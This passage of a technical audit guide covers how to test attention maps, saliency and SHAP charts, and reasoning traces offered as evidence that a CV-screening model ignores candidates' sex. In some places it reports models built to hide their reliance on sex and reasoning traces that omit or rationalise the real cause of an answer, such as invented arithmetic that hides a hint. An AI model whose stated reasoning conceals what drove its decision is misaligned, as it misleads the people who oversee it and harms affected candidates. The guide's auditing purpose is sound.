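| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

Attention hardly mattered for AG News, so its maps gave neither side any evidence. On three of the four remaining tasks, the original weights were far better guides than the adversary's, which is good evidence that they contained information about which words were useful.

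The film reviews are the clearest case because that adversary was as accurate as the original model. The diabetes adversary itself scored only 0.690, so part of the gap there may come from a worse model rather than from misleading attention. On anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the dataset, where a few words are enough to reveal the answer, making it hard for the adversary to find a very different map.

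With smaller values of λ, the adversaries matched the original models' F1 scores on all four tasks but had substantially different maps. The average distance was between 0.41 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 0.69 for maps with no overlap. So Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how freely the maps could vary, but complete models can perform equally well with different maps. Pruthi and colleagues' occupation model, which was built to conceal its reliance on sex, is an example.

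Attention maps can also differ even when nobody tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their models from eight random starting points. The maps for short sentiment texts stayed much the same, but those for the records of patients without diabetes varied widely. A provider that retrains its model may therefore get a different map even if it changes nothing else.

#### Does erasing the darkest words change the decision?

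Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer. This is an easier test than whether they identify the important words in the original text. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

Erasing the highest attention weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in the study's main model, erasing the highest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases on each of four datasets. Some of these cases reflect harmless redundancy in the text, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

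They then erased weights in order, from highest to lowest, until the decision changed. If attention ranked the inputs well, this should have taken few erasures, but ranking them by gradient often took fewer. In each model that blended words together before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without blending, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

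Serrano and Smith often had to erase many of the small weights before the decision changed, so words with small weights sometimes decided the result together. This weakens the CV provider's argument that a first name did not matter because its pale shading indicates a small weight.

Later work found conditions under which attention does better. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carried about the model's output. In recurrent models with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, higher weights tended to fall on more informative states, but the order became unreliable when weights were close together. Scaled dot-product attention, which transformers generally use, did less well in the comparison.

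### What each side meant by an explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to identify the words responsible for a prediction. By that standard, an attention map has a serious problem if a very different map could accompany the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the standard was coherent and worth testing, but pointed out that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision. Several plausible accounts can coexist, and testing them requires human readers, whom neither side had consulted.

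The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both allow that attention weights may contain useful information, but neither supports treating an attention map as the one true account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their adversarial models should give pause to researchers looking for such an account.

For an auditor, which meaning applies depends on the exhibit's purpose. A plausible map may be good enough to help recruiters catch errors, but the CV provider is using its map to prove that a first name had no influence. For that, the map must be faithful, and it must be reliable about the words it shades lightly.

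### Many layers and heads

The CV model is a transformer that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its attention map is harder to read than the maps from 2019. The earlier models usually had one or two attention layers, while the CV model might have 1,024 attention heads.

The labels along the edge of the map are also misleading in every layer after the first. By layer 20, the vector at the position of "hockey" has taken in information from earlier words many times, perhaps including "Maria". A model may therefore use the name even when the map is dark over "hockey" and pale over "Maria", because information about the name can travel through the later word. This concern fits Serrano and Smith's finding that models that blended the whole text kept their decisions through far more erasures than models that blended only neighbouring words.

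The name can also influence the answer indirectly, through the reasoning trace. Suppose it led the model to write "may not suit a physically demanding site" 200 words before its answer. A map of the final step could show strong attention to that phrase and none to the name, so the auditor should ask which step of the output the map shows.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in a language model put most of their attention on tokens with almost no meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls these tokens attention sinks. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the highest attention in 98% of heads. Full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning can also be sinks. The effect is slight in the early layers and grows in the middle and deep ones.

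A common explanation for heavy attention on the first token is that softmax makes the weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token can absorb it because every later token can attend to it. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

Sinks affect what a reader sees. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, 6% to the job titles, 1% to the first name and 3% to everything else. An unaltered map has one black square and is nearly white elsewhere. If the provider drops the marker and rescales the rest, the job titles rise to 60% and the name to 10%. The new map suggests that the model concentrates on relevant experience, when the head may have been doing almost nothing. Removing the marker is a sensible way to make the map readable,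 but the provider should disclose it.

Auditors also can't safely assume that every sink is idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that the same dark stripe can come from two computations. In the first, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the second, the value vector is of ordinary size and the head sends the same information to many tokens at once.

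Fesser and colleagues could not distinguish idle sinks from broadcasting sinks by attention alone, so they had to measure the vectors and then change them. Setting an idle sink's value to zero made little difference to the model, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did make a difference. Their evidence from trained models comes from vision transformers, which process images, so it doesn't establish how common each kind is in language models. In the CV model, the first token cannot carry information about the candidate because it cannot draw on later tokens, but a line break after the personal details could carry such information.

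Some recent language models have components that reduce sinks. Su and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next, which can turn down a head's output directly, and GPT-OSS, which has a learned term to absorb spare attention. Maps from such models may look cleaner, but they still have the problems with vector length and blended words described earlier.

### Combining attention with other methods

Attention may be more useful as part of an explanation than on its own. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiplied each attention weight by a gradient that measures how much the output would respond to a change in that weight. They then used Shapley values, the averaging method behind SHAP, to turn the results into scores for words.

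The tests used versions of BERT that classify text. One test hid the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A larger fall meant the method had found more influential words. On film reviews, random scores produced a fall of 0.039, attention alone 0.133, SHAP 0.178 and the best combined method 0.236. Another test kept only the top 20% of words and checked how well the model reproduced its original predictions. SHAP had an F1 score of 0.859 on this test, ahead of the same combined method at 0.812 and attention alone at 0.752.

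Attention alone was clearly better than chance but clearly worse than the methods that also measured the effect on the output. If the CV provider's "attention map" includes gradients, the auditor should test it as a feature attribution.

Eggen and colleagues also warn against reading too much into experiments that alter attention weights without retraining, because the rest of the model learned to work with the original weights. A large change in the output may show only that the alteration disrupted the model. Any such test needs a control, such as altering the weights on randomly chosen words in the same way.

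### Raising attention on purpose

If attention to a word determines its influence, increasing that attention should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on four language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, because they suspected that these tokens help models keep track of earlier text. Average attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24% where they measured it.

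GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances but got worse over some longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points.

Adding commas at clause boundaries worked better than adding random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, not because of how much attention they get. But they put the random words in random places, so the positions of the commas may explain part of the difference.

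Dangal and Shakya also asked models to recall one of four facts and concluded, less convincingly, that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict recall. Of their two strongest models, the one whose attention fell less recalled the right fact more often. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the smaller LLaMA, and OPT was right in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. This comparison is poor evidence that attention didn't help, though two models are too few to prove that it did.

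The main experiment also has limits that matter to an auditor:

- The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and none had the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.
- They confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five apart, although many of the disappointing results concern distances of 40 to 90.
- They ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds, so they regard the harm to the larger one as preliminary.
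- They gave the same bonus to every head in every layer, which could have helped some heads and disrupted others.

The experiment shows that an average rise in attention need not improve a model's behaviour. Attention to a first name in a CV could still have an effect, and the auditor has to test for it on the CV model.

### A test procedure for the CV model

All but one of the following steps require the weights of the model that customers use. If the provider's product runs on a hosted model and nobody can supply those weights, the auditor should record the map as untestable and not count it as evidence. Otherwise, the auditor and the provider should agree on the CVs, the number of runs and the pass marks before anyone sees a result.

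1. **Recompute the map in every head.** Use the original CV, instructions and reasoning trace, and keep the start marker and punctuation in the picture. Then see how typical the submitted map is. A first name that is pale in 1,000 of 1,024 heads is different from one that is pale in the head the provider happened to choose.

2. **Multiply by vector length.** Redraw the map using Kobayashi and colleagues' measure and check whether the name is still pale and the job titles are still dark.

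3. **Compare it with other maps.** Repeat the same CV ten times, then draw the map for 50 other candidates, half of whom the model invited. If the maps for invited and rejected candidates look the same, the map doesn't explain why this candidate was rejected.

4. **Block the words.** Stop all other tokens from drawing on the job titles, in every layer and head, and rescale the remaining weights. Let the model write its reasoning again, because the words might affect the answer through the trace. Record the change in the share of runs that end in rejection, or in the probability of rejection if the software reports it. A simple count of reversed decisions on clear-cut cases would miss smaller effects. Do the same with the first name, and with equally long sets of random words as a control.

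5. **Try the map on a model with a known bias.** Ask the provider to train a copy of the model to favour men, and confirm the bias with paired tests. Then draw the copy's map by the provider's method. If the first name is still pale, the method can miss exactly the kind of influence that the provider wants to rule out.

6. **Change the CV itself.** Run paired tests on the product, changing the name and then other signs of sex. This step needs no access to the weights.

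Blocking attention to a name in every layer and head is almost the same as deleting the name from the CV, because information can only leave the name's position through attention. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the last step. The other steps are worth doing if the provider still wants to rely on the map, or if recruiters see it when they make decisions.

| Test | What a pass would support | What a fail would support |
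|---|---|---|
| Every head | The submitted map is typical of the model | The provider's choice of head shaped the picture |
| Vector length | The name contributed little to the outputs of the layers examined | The pale shading understated the name's contribution |
| Other maps | The map reflects something specific to this decision | The map shows a general habit, such as attending to headings |
| Blocking | On these CVs, the job titles affected the recommendation more than random words did, and the name did not | The map does not reliably identify what affected the recommendation |
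| Biased copy | The method can reveal this kind of bias in a similar model | Pale shading over a name is not evidence that sex had no effect |
| Paired CVs | The changes tested had no effect larger than the test could detect | Sex, or a sign of it, affects the recommendation |

If the map passed the first five tests, the auditor could conclude only that, on the CVs tested, it gave a fair picture of the influence of the job titles and the first name. This conclusion would not cover other signs of sex unless the auditor had tested those words too. If the map failed, the auditor would have reason to disregard it, but not to conclude that the model discriminates, because a model that treats women and men equally can also have a misleading attention map.

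## Testing a saliency map

The CV provider's attribution chart ranks the candidate's first name near the bottom. Unlike an attention map, this kind of chart usually comes from a method that measures how the output responds to the input. But each method defines that response differently, so two correctly computed charts of the same decision can rank the same inputs differently.

### How the methods calculate influence

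The first saliency maps used the plain gradient, which is ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* for feature *i* of an input *x*, where *f* is the model's output. It describes only tiny changes. Integrated gradients covers a larger one. It starts from a baseline *x′*, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

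SHAP estimates Shapley values. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* have their real values and the rest take values from a comparison group. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features can be added. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one feature from the complete input and records the change in the output.

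Grad-CAM is for image networks. It uses the coarse maps from the last convolutional layer, each of which shows where a certain pattern occurs in the image. It weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part. LIME makes its altered copies by hiding random patches of an image or random words of a text, and its linear model gives more weight to the copies closest to the original.

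### When correct methods disagree

Suppose a model deducts one point from a CV that contains a woman's first name or the name of a women's college, but deducts no more if it contains both. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the name is present and *x*<sub>2</sub> be 1 if the college is present. The penalty is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

A candidate's CV contains both the name and the college, so the penalty is *f*(1, 1) = 1. The gradient is 0 for each sign because their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change in either doesn't affect the penalty. Leave-one-out also gives 0 for each, because if either sign is deleted, the other still triggers the full penalty.

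The Shapley value of the name is 0.5, the average of its effects in the two possible orders. Adding the name to an empty CV raises the penalty from 0 to 1, while adding it after the college changes nothing. The college also has a value of 0.5, by the same calculation. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same values, since the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.

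| Method | Name | College | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | The effect of a tiny change |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | The effect of removing this sign alone |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | This sign's share of the whole penalty |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | The slope added up from a blank CV to this one |

All of these scores are correct, but they suit different questions. For a candidate deciding whether to leave her first name off her CV, the relevant score is the zero, because removing the name alone would not help. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises women needs the other scores, or the effect of removing both signs together. A leave-one-out chart of this candidate's CV would put both signs at the bottom, although together they account for the entire penalty.

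Such disagreements are common. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This may make a model easier to work with, but if the developer has trained for agreement, an auditor should give that agreement less weight.

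Researchers also disagree about how to score explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares several criteria, including two common ones. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the features the explanation picks out, and sufficiency measures how far it falls with only those features. Suppose an explanation of the capped penalty picks out only the first name. The penalty is still 1 whether that name is the only feature kept or the only one removed, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. A provider that reports one faithfulness score should therefore state which criterion it used and why.

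### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that outlines objects without using any model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first, the model randomisation test, replaces the trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the model has learned. A map that explains the model should then change substantially. In the main version, the tester randomises the layer nearest the output first and works back through the network, drawing a new map at each stage.

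The data randomisation test involves shuffling the labels of the training images and training a new model on them. The researchers trained each model until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If the maps from this model resemble those from the properly trained one, the maps give no information about the real link between images and labels.

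The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several measures. Spearman rank correlation checks whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order, with or without the plus and minus signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch. Another measure compares the edges in the two maps.

| Method | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Grad-CAM | Passed | The maps changed in both tests |
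| Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | The maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Mixed | The maps looked similar and scored as similar on SSIM, edges and unsigned rank correlation, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, which produces sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. The verdicts depended partly on the measure, because Grad-CAM clustered with the two methods that failed when similarity was measured by SSIM. Even so, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, concluded that methods that fail these tests can't help users understand a model, however well they do on other metrics.

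### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images could explain the failures. One of the 2018 datasets consisted of handwritten digits on a blank background. A good map of a trained model should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

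Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained model and a random one should respond to different parts of an image. In one task, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained model and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test. They still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they showed that a method can fail the test because of the task, and that on better tasks the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

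Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further flaws, one of them in the similarity measure. They proved that SSIM is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated noise, so a program that ignored the model and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which helps explain why they scored so well.

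The other flaw is that randomisation starts at the output, which leaves the early layers intact. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

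They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not rank the methods that pass. They suggested several repairs:

- compare only the parts of the image to which the early layers respond
- leave out whatever passes through the skip connections
- keep the plus and minus signs, which was enough for integrated gradients to pass in earlier work that they cite

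They also thought that randomising from the input end might be more informative. But some of these repairs have to be tailored to a particular network, which makes the test less simple than the original.

Researchers still use the test, with these caveats. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledged the criticism. But it called the variant whose maps changed most the "best", which is close to the ranking that Binder and colleagues advised against.

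*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, treats passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Passing is necessary only when the task is suitable, since a good method can otherwise fail, and it is not sufficient because random dots can pass. The test would show even less about the CV provider's chart. LIME and the versions of SHAP that only query the model calculate their scores from its outputs, so a random model will almost always produce a different chart. The test could catch a software error, such as a program that reloads an old chart, but it could not show that the new chart was right.

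### Tests with a known answer

A stronger test is to build a model when the researcher already knows what its predictions will depend on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on an irrelevant cue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child below the age of puberty. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to that age group more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal models whose predictions changed this way less than 10% of the time.

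The researchers measured how closely each saliency map matched the correct answer, a map that highlighted only the tag. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, plain gradients scored 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal model, which ignored it. In a task with photographs of dogs, the normal model's maps matched the tag more closely (0.76) than the other model's did (0.71). The maps could highlight a visible cue, but they often did so when the model wasn't using it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

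Finding an unknown cue is harder. To test this, the researchers gave both models ordinary X-rays without the tag and checked whether the maps differed. They concluded that the maps would not alert a user. The figures are less clear, because the two models' gradient maps had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But a real user would have only one of the models, and a difference between the maps wouldn't identify the tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scored explanations differently and argued that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

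The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave models that relied on a cue a median rating of 4, and people who saw saliency maps gave them a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues. A median of 3 is more cautious but is not a rejection. The only group to reject those models had been warned and had used another kind of explanation, which tests for a concept that the user names in advance.

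An auditor should therefore decide what to look for before opening the chart. The study advises calculating attributions on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the output that the cue is supposed to favour. In the CV case, the auditor would calculate attributions for the rejection score on CVs that mention a women's college or maternity leave.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images provide another kind of known answer, because radiologists can mark where a disease is. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) compared saliency maps with two types of network built to locate objects, and also applied the randomisation test. Saporta et al. (2022) created a benchmark of chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each finding. Saliency maps located the findings less accurately than radiologists did.

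In the latest and largest study of this kind, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions. On 520 findings from the 2022 benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the better model and 38.1% for the other. A separate group of radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

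A saliency map that misses the diseased area may still be faithful to the model. If a model recognises a disease from a hospital's scanner settings, a faithful map should highlight something outside the lung. A failed location test can therefore reflect an error in the map or in the model, and an auditor can separate the two only with further tests, such as covering the highlighted area and running the model again.

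Chapagai and colleagues therefore also asked whether a hospital could use a map to tell when a particular diagnosis is wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the corners and edges of the picture. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital. But the maps for wrong findings were usually as concentrated on the chest as the maps for correct ones.

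The model's own confidence predicted errors better than the map measure did, though only modestly well. The researchers built an error detector from confidence scores at the original hospital and then added the map measure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. For one model, adding the map measure made the detector worse in Hanoi, because concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

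These maps had passed the model randomisation test. After the researchers randomised the final layer, the new maps' average rank correlation with the originals was 0.03 for one model and −0.13 for the other. The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they did not help to identify the models' mistakes. The researchers tried only one way of summarising a map and did not study how doctors would use the maps, so a doctor might learn more from a heatmap than the researchers could from their summary.

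The result has a mathematical explanation for one of the two models. In networks that end by averaging their last layer, the values in the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score, apart from constants, before the negative values are removed. The map therefore shows where in the picture the score came from, but it gives no independent evidence that the score is right. Strong evidence for a false alarm lies in the chest, as it does for a real disease.

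### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from an attribution score alone. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get by itself.

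Suppose a recruitment model's score rises steadily from 0 for no experience to 1 for ten years, and the comparison group is spread evenly over that range. A candidate with five years scores 0.5, which is the group's average, so SHAP gives experience a value of 0. One more year would still raise the candidate's score by 0.1. The zero means the candidate's experience is average, but a reader could easily take it to mean that experience doesn't matter.

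The theorem generalises this. For any attribution score and any behaviour near the candidate, a sufficiently flexible model exists that has both. So an auditor who sees only the score cannot tell a model that responds to a feature from one that ignores it. Suppose the auditor adopts some rule, such as "a score below 0.01 means no influence". The rule's specificity is its chance of clearing a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is its chance of catching one that relies on it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

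$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guesswork.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat random guessing on images.

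The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- If the auditor knows that the model is simple, the scores can be informative. In a linear model, the scores of a few candidates are enough to work out the weights.
- For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer.
- The theorem doesn't cover LIME, though LIME has no guarantee of its own.
- It assumes features with a range of values, so it does not directly apply to a yes-or-no feature such as whether a CV mentions a women's college.
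- Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the result.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. They calculated that for ten features and a model whose output can't jump suddenly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. That is a lot for one CV, but a narrow question, such as the effect of replacing Maria with Mario, may need far fewer.

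Newer evidence from language models suggests that attribution scores may also be unreliable about the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of adjusting those features. SHAP's scores had a modest correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their correlation with the direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study tested internal features rather than words in a prompt, but a provider that uses red and green bars to show the direction of effects should still show that the colours are right.

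### Correlated features

A further problem is that signs of sex on a CV tend to occur together. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are closely correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. If an applicant's first name and college carry the same information, the model may rely on the name after one training run and the college after another, so their ranking can reverse up to half the time. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

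They conclude that a SHAP-based audit for proxy discrimination, in which other features stand in for sex, is a coin toss. This is too strong for an audit of one fixed model, because they accept that SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each model, and the version on sale either uses the college or doesn't. Their result does mean a chart of last year's version is poor evidence about this year's, even if the provider retrained on the same data. They recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. That average describes the training method, so it would not show how the version on sale treats a particular candidate.

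SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem cannot be a proof that the two are incompatible. A provider's expert who summarises it that way has misread it.

### Trust, understanding and metrics

People's reactions to a saliency map are a poor substitute for these tests. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed each of 166 people, mostly computing graduates, one kind of map (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). Each person looked at maps for 12 types of object, estimated how accurately the model classified each type, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

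| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | No significant difference between the three |
| Average error in estimating the model's accuracy | Grad-CAM 18 percentage points, guided backpropagation 20, LIME 21 |
| Wrong predictions about individual images | Grad-CAM 37%, guided backpropagation 39%, LIME 40% |
| Seven mathematical metrics | Guided backpropagation was best on four, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one |

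People trusted all three methods equally and understood the model slightly better with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, although it had failed the 2018 randomisation tests. Within each group, better scores on several metrics were associated with worse estimates. The difference in wrong predictions between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation was not statistically significant. Nobody did the tasks without a map, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped.

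A provider may submit a survey in which recruiters found its chart clear and trustworthy, but this is only evidence of their opinions. To show that the chart helps recruiters understand the model, the provider would have to test whether they predict the model's recommendations better with the chart than without it.

### Checking the CV provider's chart

Besides the method and the comparison group, the auditor needs to know which output the bars explain and whether they show averages over all candidates. The provider chose all four and has an interest in the result, so the auditor should recalculate the scores with at least one other method. If leave-one-out gives the first name a score near zero and SHAP gives it a much higher one, the CV probably contains other details that provide the same information as the name.

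An influence of sex can be real and still not appear on the chart:

| Why the influence disappears | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Several signs of sex each trigger the full effect | Replace all the signs together as well as one at a time |
| The effect is divided among many short bars | Treat the name, pronouns, college, maternity leave and sports as one feature and score that |
| The name helps men and harms women, so the average is near zero | Ask for separate charts for women and men, and for averages that ignore the sign |
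| The effect is large for only a few candidates | Look at the highest individual scores as well as the average |
| The name influences the reasoning trace, which the provider kept fixed | Let the model write a new trace for every altered CV |

A feature's average effect can be small even when it strongly affects some candidates. If a female first name raises the chance of rejection by 20 percentage points for one candidate in 20 and has no effect on the others, the average is one percentage point. The bar for first name would be near the bottom of the chart, even though hundreds of women in a pool of 10,000 candidates could be affected.

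Short bars may also be noise. The CV model can give different answers to the same CV, and LIME and SHAP calculate the bars from its answers to many altered copies. If the model rejects a candidate half the time, an estimate of that rate from ten runs has a typical error of 16 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,500 runs. The provider should repeat the whole calculation and report how much each bar changes.

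The result also depends on how the method removes a word. Deleting "Maria" leaves a CV with no name, and the model may treat the missing name as a sign of carelessness. Replacing it with "Mario" keeps the CV realistic and measures the difference the provider's claim is about.

The biased-copy test for attention maps also works for the chart. The test is stronger if an analyst charts both the biased copy and an unbiased one without knowing which is which, because it then also checks whether the chart wrongly indicates bias in the unbiased copy. If the underlying model is hosted and the provider can't retrain it, a hidden instruction to mark down women's colleges can create the bias instead, provided that tests with paired CVs confirm the model follows it.

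Whatever the chart shows, the auditor should run paired tests that include the proxies. Because the penalty is capped, replacing Maria with Mario on a CV that lists a women's college changes nothing, so a name-swap test on those CVs alone would clear a biased model. The auditor needs several versions of each CV: one with no signs of sex except the name, one with a neutral name and a single other sign, and one in which every sign changes together. If a CV mentions maternity leave, the auditor also needs a version with a break of the same length for another reason. A model that marks down both breaks equally is penalising time away from work, which may still put women at a disadvantage, while one that marks down maternity leave more is treating a sign of sex as a reason for rejection.

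## Testing whether a reasoning trace reports what decided the answer

None of the CV provider's 500 reasoning traces mentions sex. This supports the provider's claim only if the traces would have mentioned sex whenever sex affected a recommendation. To test that, the auditor has to change the CVs or the traces themselves and see what happens to the recommendations and stated reasons, because reading the traces more carefully can't settle it.

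A trace can misreport a decision in four ways:

| Failure | Example in the CV case | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Maternity leave counts against a candidate. The trace discusses only her qualifications, and everything in it is true. | Planting a cue or supplying a key fact |
| Rationalisation | The leave counts against her, but the trace blames thin management experience, which the model accepts in similar men. | Reversing the question or swapping the candidates |
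| Unused reasoning | The trace weighs six job requirements, but the model would have rejected her whatever the trace contained. | Cutting or editing the trace |
| Silent correction of an error | The job requires five years' experience. The trace counts three where the CV shows seven, and the model recommends an interview without correcting the figure. | Checking the steps against the CV and the answer |

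A single trace can both omit the real reason for an answer and give a false one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's trace reached 4 through invented arithmetic instead of citing the hint.

### Checking the steps against the answer

This test needs only the traces, CVs and recommendations already in the folder. For each trace, the auditor lists the factual statements, compares them with the CV and checks whether the recommendation follows from them. If the model reached the right result despite a mistake in the trace, it probably took the information straight from the CV.

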